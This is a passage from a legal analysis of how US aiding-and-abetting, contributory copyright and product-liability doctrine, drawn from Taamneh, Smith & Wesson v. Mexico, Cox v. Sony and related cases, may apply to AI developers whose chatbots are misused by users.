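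Lower courts have since had to decide how unusual a service must be. In *Atchley*, victims of attacks in Iraq sued drug and medical-equipment companies that had sold supplies to the country's health ministry while the militia Jaysh al-Mahdi controlled it. They alleged that the companies paid cash bribes, typically 20 per cent of a contract's price, and added free, off-the-books goods that the militia could sell on the black market. Militia weapons and "Death to America" slogans were on display in the building where the companies' agents finalised contracts. In January 2026 the court let the claim proceed, calling the help "tailored, local assistance". In their *Atchley Cert Petition* (2026), the companies asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

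In *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025), the Second Circuit reached the opposite result, even though one bank had allegedly been warned explicitly. Standard Chartered provided trade finance and foreign exchange to two Pakistani fertiliser makers. Smugglers carried some of the fertiliser into Afghanistan, where insurgents made bombs from it. The plaintiffs alleged that an American general met the bank's executives in January 2013, told them that this fertiliser was involved in about 80 per cent of American bomb casualties in Afghanistan, and urged them to drop the customers. The bank kept serving both companies. The court accepted that the bank was by then generally aware of its indirect role, but held that it had not knowingly and substantially assisted the attacks. JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks* (2025) quotes the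 court's conclusion that the banks may have been negligent, "but indifference is not enough".

Doing something new for a suspect customer seems to matter more than continuing to serve it. Parr describes a 2023 ruling on a similar claim against Standard Chartered. The trial judge let the case proceed because the bank had allegedly made a specially structured loan, after the warning, to increase production of the explosive ingredient. That ruling came before *Ashley* and is not easy to reconcile fully with it, but a loan designed to expand output is further from routine banking than processing payments is.

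### Equal treatment and a hosted model

Offering a consumer chatbot to everyone helps its developer's defence. Anyone can open an account, and a man asking about a shotgun gets the same product as a student asking about an essay. If the developer has done nothing for him that it does not do for other users, there is little evidence that it wanted him to succeed. The argument is weaker when a developer adapts a model for one customer or gives that customer access to a system the public cannot use. In another case that Parr covers, a trial judge allowed a claim against the telecoms company MTN over its joint venture with an Iranian front company, partly because the services MTN supplied were not open to the public.

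Marketing can also undermine the defence. Thomas noted that the platforms had given ISIS no "special treatment or words of encouragement". A developer that advertised its model to fraudsters would have encouraged them, even if it sold them the same subscription it sold to everyone else.

The comparison with recommendation algorithms is much less favourable to developers. YouTube's algorithm chose among videos that other people had made, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer fitted to the details the user supplies. Thomas stressed that nobody had accused the platforms of "encouraging, soliciting, or advising" the attack. If ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns and explained how to use them, as Joshi alleges, it is natural to say that it advised him. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes a related argument about Section 230 from plaintiffs in the Florida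 State litigation, who say that ChatGPT engages in "direct and active communications with users" and is no "passive repository".

A developer can reply that the model treats all requests alike. The same weights and instructions produce every answer, and an answer about shotguns is specific only because the question was. No employee chose to help this user. The Free Speech Center, a First Amendment institute at Middle Tennessee State University, adds that an AI developer cannot review every output the way a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it. On this view, a language model is as agnostic as a recommendation algorithm, though its output is more elaborate.

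This reply is good evidence about the developer's state of mind, because it shows that the company did not single out a criminal for help. But it doesn't show that the help was slight, since detailed instructions are just as useful to a killer when everyone else can get them too. On the sliding scale, a tailored answer counts as more substantial assistance than a place to post videos, so the plaintiff should need less evidence of knowledge, though she would still need some. Developers also train hosted models to refuse certain requests and often run filters over the rest, so the models are not wholly indifferent to content. That should not count heavily against the developers, because the platforms in *Taamneh* also removed some ISIS material, and the Court did not treat their incomplete efforts as a reason for liability.

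If the plaintiff complains that OpenAI should have banned the user, she is alleging a failure to act, and *Taamneh* is precedent against her. A complaint about the answers concerns something that happened on OpenAI's own servers, at its expense, each time the user typed. OpenAI would respond that it only built the system and switched it on, which is how Thomas described the platforms' conduct. He wrote that they then "stood back and watched", which describes a website hosting a video better than a computer writing a reply.

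The chatbot cases differ most from *Taamneh* on nexus, the connection between the defendant's service and the attack. The Alassaf family could not connect the gunman to any of the platforms, while a plaintiff with chat logs may be able to show what the attacker asked, what the model answered and how long before the crime the exchange took place. Such a record could satisfy even a demanding test of connection, and under *Taamneh* a plaintiff who shows a closer connection needs to prove less culpability.

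Her main difficulty would be proving knowledge. Hamilton lived with one burglar and could see his money arriving. Parr replaces her with a shady accounting firm that keeps incomplete books and falsifies tax returns for millions of customers. He thinks the firm might escape liability for any one burglary, because it would be hard to show that it was consciously trying to help. Its size and automation would protect it, even though they also make the service more useful to criminals. The same reasoning protects an AI developer whose staff never see a dangerous conversation, but it offers less protection once an employee has read the conversation and left the account open. *Ashley* suggests that continuing a routine service after a warning may still not be enough for liability, but the bank's customers in that case made a lawful product that other people turned into bombs, whereas a chatbot user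 who is planning a murder is himself the wrongdoer.

### What the Court left open

Thomas assumed that the platforms mostly carried other people's material, and he did not consider a service that generates its own. He also did not have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software has processed, because the platforms' general knowledge of ISIS was not in dispute. In a non-binding remark at the *Gonzalez* oral argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would probably not cover generative AI, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

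Courts also haven't settled whether a defendant must want the wrong to succeed. The D.C. Circuit held that the Anti-Terrorism Act requires knowledge, not a specific intent to support terrorism. But the Supreme Court put more weight on intent in its 2025 ruling against Mexico, and the law firm Freshfields, in *What exactly is Aiding and Abetting anyway?* (2025), expects defendants in terrorism cases to rely on that ruling. The difference matters a lot for a developer, whose staff might learn that a user is dangerous but would hardly ever want him to succeed.

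*Taamneh* interprets a federal statute, so state courts can still apply their own rules to claims under state law. Justice Jackson wrote separately, calling the decision "narrow in important respects" and warning that its general principles might not carry over to other contexts. The Court also accepted that some services might have a duty to act against customers who misuse them. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "largely unresolved" whether an AI company has such a duty when it sees signs of planned violence.

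If a state court did recognise that duty, the victim could sue for negligence. Equal treatment would then be a much weaker defence, because a company can be careless towards everyone. It is weaker still against a claim of defective design, because a design defect is by definition present in every unit sold.

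## Mexico's suit against American gun makers

Two years after *Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to gun makers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it unanimously rejected, at the motion-to-dismiss stage, the Mexican government's suit against seven American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Glock and Colt. Justice Kagan's opinion deals with a supplier that keeps selling even though it knows some of its goods will reach criminals, which is also the position of every large AI developer.

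### Why Mexico alleged aiding and abetting

Mexico has one gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. According to its government, as many as 90 per cent of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico sued American gun makers in 2021, arguing mainly that they had been negligent in not taking reasonable care to keep their guns away from traffickers who supply the drug cartels.

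Everyone agreed that PLCAA, the statute that shields the gun industry, barred a plain negligence claim. To use the statute's predicate exception, Mexico had to show that the makers had knowingly broken a law on gun sales. But retail dealers were the ones breaking those laws. Some skipped background checks or sold to straw purchasers, who buy a gun for someone else while claiming it is for themselves.

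Mexico tried to connect the makers to those sales by accusing them of aiding and abetting. Under federal criminal law, anyone who aids a federal crime is punishable as if he had committed it, so a maker that helped a dealer make an illegal sale would itself have broken the law. But this meant Mexico had to meet the criminal law's test for an accomplice, even though it was suing for money. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2022, and a federal appeals court revived it in 2024.

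The criminal test comes from *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a Second Circuit case about forged banknotes. Peoni sold some in the Bronx to a man named Regno, who sold them to a man named Dorsey, who tried to pass them in Brooklyn. Prosecutors argued that Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes because he knew that Regno would probably resell them. Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about" and try to make it succeed, so foreseeing the resale was not enough.

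Kagan adopted Hand's formula and the limits that *Taamneh* had set on liability for failing to act and for selling ordinary goods to the public. A merchant becomes an accomplice only by doing something beyond the sale to promote the crime. If a defendant is accused of aiding a whole category of crime, its participation must have been correspondingly pervasive.

### The pharmacy that supplied Dr. Tate

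Mexico relied on *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiring with a doctor to break the narcotics laws. Direct Sales sold medicines by mail from Buffalo, New York. The doctor, John Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people and supplied morphine to addicts and dealers. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. In the last six months of 1939, Direct Sales sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was at least 300 times the average doctor's rate by weight of morphine.

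Direct Sales had encouraged large orders by offering lots of up to 5,000 tablets and a 50 per cent discount, while many competitors listed narcotics in lots of no more than 100. In August 1936 a federal narcotics agent visited its offices and warned that its drugs were reaching the illegal market. According to the trial court's opinion, the company's officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers using official order forms and could not know what happened to the drugs afterwards. Doctors could choose from more than 1,350 wholesalers, yet about 27 per cent of the 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were customers of Direct Sales.

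After the warning, Direct Sales stopped listing lots of 5,000 and sent Tate no more than 1,000 tablets per order, but it let him order as often as he liked. When he asked for 1,100 tablets on one form in 1939, the company sent 1,000 and told him to order the other 100 separately. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he anticipate future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000.

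Justice Rutledge concluded that the company had joined "both mind and hand" with Tate. It also had a stake in his crimes, since it was making profits that it knew could come only from his illegal business.

He limited this reasoning in two ways. First, it depended on the type of goods. The law tightly restricted morphine, so pushing sales far beyond medical need could only feed the illegal market. In an earlier case, *United States v. Falcone*, the defendants had sold sugar and cans to illegal distillers. Anyone may buy sugar, so heavy advertising and large orders are at most suspicious. Second, he wrote in a footnote that a seller might have "fairly broad latitude" to keep supplying a customer it strongly suspected, or even knew, to be breaking the law, as long as it did not stimulate the customer's purchases.

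### Mexico's three allegations

Mexico mainly alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Kagan doubted that this would be aiding and abetting even if true. Direct Sales had pressed a particular doctor to buy more, whereas Mexico said in its own complaint that the makers sold to all dealers on equivalent terms.

Kagan also thought Mexico had not given enough reason to believe that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico did not explain why a manufacturer would follow the conduct of individual shops two levels down. Mexico also did not name the dealers. It cited a 2010 newspaper list of the 12 dealers that had sold the most guns recovered at crime scenes, but according to the article, a dealer might be on the list because of its sales volume or location. Mexico had plausibly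 alleged only that the makers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to find them, which Kagan called indifference, as the Court had in *Taamneh*.

Even on a motion to dismiss, Kagan would not accept a bare assertion of knowledge. A plaintiff suing an AI developer therefore needs some supporting fact, such as an earlier ban or a police warning, if she alleges that the developer's staff had identified a user as dangerous. Such facts may be hard to find, because the developer holds the records of what its staff reviewed. In *Lowy*, the later case about gun advertising, Judge King was more lenient with plaintiffs who could not yet see the defendants' evidence, but he was deciding whether they had standing.

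Mexico also complained that the makers had failed to control their distribution. It said they could have barred dealers from selling guns in bulk, at gun shows or from their homes, and could have monitored dealers' sales. Kagan agreed that responsible manufacturers might well take some of these steps. But she regarded not taking them as a failure to act, which did not make a manufacturer the accomplice of every independent dealer it failed to police.

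Third, Mexico alleged that the makers designed and marketed guns to attract cartels. It pointed to military-style rifles and to Colt pistols called "El Jefe", "El Grito" and "Emiliano Zapata 1911", the last with a picture of the Mexican revolutionary. Kagan answered that many ordinary Americans lawfully buy military-style rifles, and that the pistols might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. Mexico also objected that criminals could remove the guns' serial numbers. Federal law did not require makers to prevent this, and Kagan did not think that failing to improve a design showed any wish to help criminals.

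In *Soto*, the Sandy Hook families treated Bushmaster's advertising as a wrong in itself, so they did not have to prove that the company wanted anybody to commit murder. Mexico instead used marketing as evidence that the gun makers intended to help criminals, but advertising that also appeals to lawful customers is weak evidence of that intent.

### Comparing the two cases with a chatbot

Kagan did not turn these facts into a formal test, but the main differences between Direct Sales and the gun makers are easy to compare with an AI developer's position.

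| | Direct Sales | The gun makers, as Mexico described them | Developer of a hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified wrongdoer | One named doctor | Unnamed dealers, two levels down the supply chain | An account that the developer serves directly, perhaps under a false name |
| Abnormal volume | At least 300 times the average doctor's rate | Most trafficking sales made by a small minority of dealers | Visible in usage records, but some crimes need only a few answers |
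| Special treatment | Bulk discounts, pressure selling and advice to split an order | None; equivalent terms for all dealers | Usually none for consumers; business customers may negotiate their own terms |
| Warnings | A visit from a federal agent | Occasional government data tracing guns to dealers | Automated flags, complaints from victims, contact from police |
| Lawful demand | Limited to medical need | Large | Very large |

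### Continuing to serve a suspicious account

Suppose a bank tells a developer that a particular account is using the developer's model to write emails impersonating the bank, and the developer leaves the account open. The developer has been warned about a specific customer, which Mexico could not show of the gun makers. There is also no distributor between the developer and the people writing the emails, unless the account belongs to an app company whose users are writing them.

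Under Hand's test, that would probably still not be enough. Kagan doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms could ever be aiding and abetting, and Rutledge's footnote supports her. The developer's position would be much worse if, after the warning, its sales staff offered the customer a discount for heavier use, or an engineer switched off a filter that was blocking the emails. A support employee who explained how to split a refused request into harmless-looking pieces would be acting much like the clerk who told Tate to use a second order form.

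The developer's pricing might matter too. A customer on a flat monthly fee pays the same no matter how many fraudulent emails they send, so the developer has little stake in the fraud. A business customer who pays per request brings in more revenue as the fraud grows. But Direct Sales knew that its extra profits depended on crime, and a developer would rarely know this about its revenue from a busy account.

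Rutledge's distinction between sugar and morphine also helps most developers. Ordinary text generation is closer to sugar, since it has many lawful uses and a large volume of requests is little evidence of crime. A model that can break into computer systems, and that its developer sells only to vetted security researchers, would be closer to morphine. If one of those researchers suddenly began attacking hundreds of unfamiliar networks, the developer would have a much stronger reason to suspect a crime. The comparison is imperfect because the law restricted morphine, whereas the developer would have chosen to restrict the model.

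Unlike morphine tablets, a chatbot can also encourage the user itself. If it urges a hesitant user to go ahead with a crime, the user has received something like the "stimulation" that Rutledge emphasised. But Hand's test depends on what the defendant wanted, and a company's intentions are normally those of the people who act for it. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show that the company wanted its chatbot to encourage crimes unless someone at the company wanted that.

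For this reason, developers should usually win under Hand's test, which requires a wish for the crime to succeed, even when their conduct looks bad. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under Hand's test, it would have a defence even if it had known. The argument about knowledge matters more to a negligence claim.

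### Leaving out a safeguard

A developer that never builds a system for reviewing dangerous conversations is in an even better position under *Smith & Wesson*. Its omission resembles the gun makers' failure to monitor dealers or to use serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Kagan said that omissions are especially unlikely to count as aiding and abetting in an industry that is already highly regulated, and AI developers have had far fewer specific rules than gun makers. But her general point about omissions did not depend on regulation, and *Taamneh* had applied it to social media companies.

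The decision offers no such protection against negligence claims. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out in *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, that because of PLCAA the Court did not need to consider whether the makers had been negligent. No similar statute protects AI developers, so someone injured by a chatbot user can argue directly that a reasonable company would have reviewed flagged conversations, or that a model without effective refusals has a defective design. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at the company wanted the injury to happen.

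### What the decision leaves open

The appeals court had found that Mexico adequately alleged proximate cause, even though its injuries followed a chain of sales, smuggling and shootings. Kagan did not decide that question. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a commentary sympathetic to the gun industry, argues that Mexico's poor pleading made it too easy for the Court to dispose of the suit without settling this and other disputes about PLCAA.

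One of those disputes is over what counts as a "violation" under the predicate exception. Justice Thomas wrote separately to suggest that a plaintiff may need an earlier finding that the gun company was guilty or liable, because otherwise the company has to contest its criminal guilt in a civil trial, without a criminal defendant's protections. If the Court adopted that view, suits like *Soto* would become much harder to bring, since victims usually try to prove the violation in their suit for compensation.

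Justice Jackson also agreed with the result, but for a different reason. She thought the complaint's main flaw was that Mexico had not tied its claims to particular statutory violations. In her view, Congress passed PLCAA so that legislatures, not courts, would decide what duties gun companies have. She left open whether the same business practices might amount to aiding and abetting "in distinct statutory or common-law contexts". Her argument gives little help to AI developers, because Congress has not told courts to stop developing tort law for them.

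The largest uncertainty for AI cases is how far Hand's formula extends beyond criminal law. In *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable*, lawyers at the firm Weil, Tripp and Masterson (2025), think the ruling has broader implications because it clarified civil liability for aiding and abetting. Their view has some support because Kagan relied heavily on *Taamneh*, a civil case, and treated civil and criminal aiding and abetting as closely related. But she needed the formula because Mexico alleged that the makers had violated a criminal statute.

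In *Peoni*, Hand distinguished criminal from civil liability, explaining why a man might escape prison for a loss that he would still have to pay for. He wrote that an innocent person who bought the notes from Dorsey could sue Peoni and win, because the resale was a natural consequence of what Peoni had done. He was not discussing civil aiding and abetting, so his remark does not settle what that claim requires.

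The Supreme Court has since declined to decide whether knowledge can be enough, at least under one federal statute. In January 2026 it agreed to hear a case against the technology company Cisco over alleged help with human-rights abuses, but its order in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) left out the question whether "mere knowledge rather than purpose" suffices. In June the Court held that the two statutes in the case do not allow aiding-and-abetting suits at all, as White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) reports.

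State courts do not have to follow Hand's formula when they apply their own tort law. They usually follow Section 876(b) of the Restatement, which does not require that the defendant wanted the wrong to succeed. In a state that requires actual knowledge, such as Pennsylvania, the developer that kept serving the fraudulent account could be liable if its staff had confirmed the bank's warning and the model's emails substantially helped the fraud, even though nobody at the company wanted it to work.

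## Cox v. Sony: when a service provider is liable for what subscribers copy

Copyright law used to have a rule much like the one many states apply to aiding and abetting. From 1971, federal appeals courts held that anyone who knew of another's infringement and materially contributed to it was also liable, under the doctrine of contributory infringement. The US Supreme Court adopted a much narrower rule in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. An internet provider is no longer liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows are pirating music. AI developers were citing the decision by April.

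### The video recorder and the file-sharing program

In the Supreme Court's first case on contributory infringement, the defendant lost because of its advertising. The Kalem Company filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to middlemen, who supplied theatres. Kalem argued that buyers could also use the film innocently, for example by showing it at home. In 1911 the Court held Kalem liable for the public showings because it had "invoked by advertisement" that use, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*.

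Two later cases supplied the tests that courts now apply. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony for supplying the Betamax, an early home video recorder that viewers were using to copy television programmes. Sony won by five votes to four. Justice Stevens borrowed a doctrine from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods with lawful uses. He held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers did not object to people recording their programmes to watch later. Stevens also held that such recording was fair use even without permission.

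*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) was about software for sharing files over the internet. Napster, an earlier service, had kept a central index of its users' music files and shut down after it could not comply with a court order to block pirated songs. Grokster and StreamCast distributed similar software without a central index, so they could not control it once people had downloaded it. An appeals court held that *Sony* protected them because the software had some lawful uses. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses.

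The justices inferred that object from three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, who they knew were looking for pirated music. Neither had tried to develop a filter. The software also displayed advertisements, so the companies earned more when people used it more. The Court said the missing filter would not have been enough without the other evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases open weights could not rely on its lack of control over them as a defense if it had promoted the model for an illegal purpose.

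### Thirteen strikes and a billion dollars

In *Cox*, Sony was one of the copyright owners suing. In 2013 and 2014 its music company and other record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices identifying connections used to share songs illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended with Cox closing the account. Over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

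A jury found Cox liable for both contributory infringement and vicarious infringement, which requires the ability to control the copying and a direct profit from it. It awarded the labels $1 billion, or slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. A federal appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. But it upheld the contributory claim because Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular accounts and kept them open for the revenue, expecting the infringement to continue.

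All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by encouraging it through specific acts, as Grokster had, or that the provider sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged piracy with warnings and suspensions rather than promoting it, and internet access has many lawful uses.

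Ochoa objects that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. In Betamax, Sony sold a recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer, so it could not know which buyers would copy illegally. A service provider deals with its customers continuously and may learn that one of them is infringing. The harder question is whether it must then stop serving that customer. Thomas answered no without discussing why the Betamax rule should apply. The objection is stronger for a hosted AI model, because the developer supplies each answer separately and can refuse any of them.

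### Why Justice Sotomayor would have kept aiding and abetting

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas had narrowed the law unnecessarily. *Sony* and *Grokster* had each found one basis for liability, and neither had ruled out others that courts recognise elsewhere in tort law, such as aiding and abetting. She also pointed to a 1998 statute that protects internet companies from copyright damages if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Cox had failed to qualify for that protection. She argued that providers have little reason to comply with the statute's conditions if they face no realistic risk of liability. Thomas replied that the statute only creates extra defences and does not make anybody liable.

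Citing *Taamneh*, Sotomayor required proof that the defendant wanted the wrongdoer to succeed. But she would let a court infer this if the defendant knew its help was substantially certain to lead to infringement and helped anyway. Cox did not know enough to support that inference. A notice identified a household's connection but did not show which family member had used it, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's connections served whole universities, hospitals or smaller internet companies with thousands of users.

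A developer of a consumer chatbot would find it harder to rely on that reasoning, because an account usually belongs to one person and the developer's records contain what that person asked for. If an employee read a conversation in which a user was planning a fraud, but didn't close the account, a judge following Sotomayor could infer that the company intended to help. The reasoning is more useful to a developer that sells access through a programming interface, because an app's thousands of users may all reach the model through one account.

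Trial courts have already disagreed about how much a specific warning matters. A photographer said he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and that it had done nothing. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let his claims proceed. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* reports that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. In *Lee v. SBS*, a man complained that eBay had knowingly left up listings for karaoke machines that infringed his copyrights. The court held that this was not inducement, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*. The facts also differed, since eBay had apparently acted on the notices it received. The Twitter ruling is still hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, because ignoring a notice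 neither encourages infringement nor turns a general service into a specialised one.

### AI suits since Cox

In most AI suits, *Cox* has led plaintiffs to withdraw claims before a judge could rule on them. The New York Times and other newspapers had argued that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT users who obtained copies of their articles. They gave up the claim after OpenAI asked for judgment based on *Cox*. The AI copyright litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) that Judge Stein then dismissed the claim permanently. Because the newspapers had agreed to the dismissal, he did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. He also refused to let two of them add new theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. Music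 publishers suing Anthropic dropped their secondary claims too, and the law firm McKool Smith thinks *Cox* was probably why.

Authors suing NVIDIA have had more success. They say that NVIDIA gave customers of its NeMo Megatron toolkit scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a collection of training data that included about 196,640 books, many of them pirated. NVIDIA (2026) argued that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform with many legitimate uses. On 5 May 2026, Judge Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. He considered only the scripts rather than the whole toolkit, and because the scripts allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement, he found that the authors had plausibly alleged a service tailored to infringement. He also accepted their inducement theory, rejecting NVIDIA's argument that they needed to point to advertising. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v.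 NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that he held advertising to be only one example of inducement, and that writing and distributing the code could be another.

Advertising is central to the film studios' case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI. The studios allege that MiniMax used their superheroes in social media advertisements and paid Instagram users to do the same, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026). MiniMax also allegedly sponsored tutorials on making scenes such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman. This alleged promotion is close to the evidence in *Grokster*. On 22 May 2026 Judge Blumenfeld declined to dismiss the case, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", MLex reports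 in *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

Midjourney, another image company the studios are suing, argued in July that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios replied in August that their complaints contained many allegations of intent and that Midjourney had not addressed their vicarious liability claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026).

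*Cox* did not change the law on vicarious infringement, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to use it more. Most courts have said that a provider has enough control if it can cut a user off, which the developer of any hosted model can do. It is harder to show that the provider profits directly from the infringement. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that access to the pirated books attracted customers. A developer that charges for each image of a famous character would be more exposed to such a claim than one that charges a flat fee for a general assistant.

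### A general assistant and a tool with one use

A general assistant should usually pass both of Thomas's tests. It can draft letters, explain homework and write code, so it isn't tailored to any particular wrong, and a developer that trains it to refuse some requests is hardly encouraging those requests. For this reason, the law firm Sterne Kessler expects *Cox* to limit secondary claims against generative AI companies, in *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that a model optimised to write like a human author might be tailored to infringement or induce it. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because writing well has many lawful uses and under *Sony* a product need only be capable of them.

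Suppose a company sells an app that turns photographs of clothed people into sexual images, and advertises it for use on people who have not agreed. The person in the photograph would usually sue for invasion of privacy, so copyright law would not decide the case. But if a court borrowed copyright law's two tests, the advertising would be strong evidence of inducement.

The company would have a better chance on the tailoring test, because it could argue that some adults use the app on photographs of themselves. The appeals court in *Grokster* accepted a similar argument about software that people used mainly for piracy. A plaintiff could answer that consensual use is not commercially significant if almost nobody pays for it. She would be safer relying on how the company promoted the app than on the proportion of customers who misused it.

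If the app ran on another company's general image model, the model's developer could still point to the model's many other uses. The victim would need evidence about what the developer did for this customer, such as helping it get past a filter against nudity. Tigar's ruling gives her another possible argument when a general service contains a specialised feature. If an image editor with a hundred ordinary functions had a button for removing clothes, she could base her claim on that button. The argument is much less useful against a chatbot that writes fraudulent emails, because it uses the same ability to write honest business letters.

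### How much of this carries over to tort law

Thomas relied heavily on the wording of the Copyright Act, which does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. He was reluctant to add forms of secondary liability that the Court's precedents had not recognised. State judges themselves developed the tort rules on aiding and abetting, so they have no similar reason to be reluctant. The rule that Thomas rejected, knowledge plus material contribution, is also very close to section 876(b) of the Restatement, so a state court that adopted *Cox* for ordinary torts would have to abandon much of its own law.

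Even federal trademark law still has a different rule. Under *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a company is liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The Supreme Court did not mention *Inwood* in *Cox*, and Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes the trademark rule as separate, older and potentially broader. This could matter for fraud, because an email that impersonates a bank will normally use the bank's name. A bank that had warned an AI developer about a fraudulent account might therefore have a trademark claim against the developer. The developer would probably argue that *Cox* has undermined *Inwood*. Ochoa expects defendants to try this argument, and sees no good reason why general principles of secondary liability should differ between copyrights and trademarks.

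In tort cases, developers can point to a broader pattern. In *Taamneh*, the Mexican government's suit and then *Cox*, the Court refused to treat continued ordinary service as participation in a customer's wrong. A state judge might find this persuasive, but the reasons for leniency are weaker when the service is a chatbot and the harm is a death. Closing a chatbot account usually affects one person, whereas cutting off a home internet connection punishes a whole household.

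The inducement test should apply more easily in tort cases, because section 876(b) already covers "encouragement" as well as assistance. *Cox* therefore gives tort plaintiffs little they did not already have. They also cannot use copyright's broad version of vicarious liability, since tort law normally limits vicarious liability to employers and others who act through an agent.

### When the model makes the copy

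Cox only carried the songs that its subscribers chose and shared, whereas an image generator produces the picture itself. A copyright owner can therefore claim direct infringement, which requires no knowledge or intent, so neither of the tests in *Cox* applies. The studios have made direct claims against both MiniMax and Midjourney. According to Loeb & Loeb, they allege that MiniMax's images often contained costumes, backgrounds and other details "beyond what was specified in the prompt". Those details help the direct claim because they did not come from the user.

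AI companies answer that the user makes the copy by typing the request, much as a viewer made one by pressing a button on the Betamax. In a similar argument against CNN, the AI search company Perplexity says it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. The comparison with the Betamax is imperfect because a Betamax could copy only what a broadcaster was showing, whereas a user can ask an image model for a Star Wars robot without supplying a picture of one. Judge Blumenfeld reproduced an example with R2-D2 and C-3PO in his ruling against MiniMax, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes in *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026).

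Unlike direct copyright infringement, most torts require proof of fault, so someone who loses money to an email that a chatbot wrote would still have more to prove. But if a court decides that the developer produced the email, the developer can no longer defend itself as a company that merely carried a customer's words.

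## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a chatbot treated as a product

A plaintiff can avoid the limits on aiding and abetting by claiming that a chatbot is defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring such a claim against the maker of a chatbot app. The ruling was the first in a group of suits over chatbots and young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The mother's son had hurt only himself, but the victim of a crime committed with ChatGPT who claims that it was defective would also first have to persuade a judge that product liability law covers chatbots.

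### From a speed filter to social media

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened the messaging app Snapchat to record their speed with a filter that displayed it over a picture. The parents of two of the men sued the app's maker, Snap, for negligent design. They alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew or should have known that people were driving dangerously to record such speeds.

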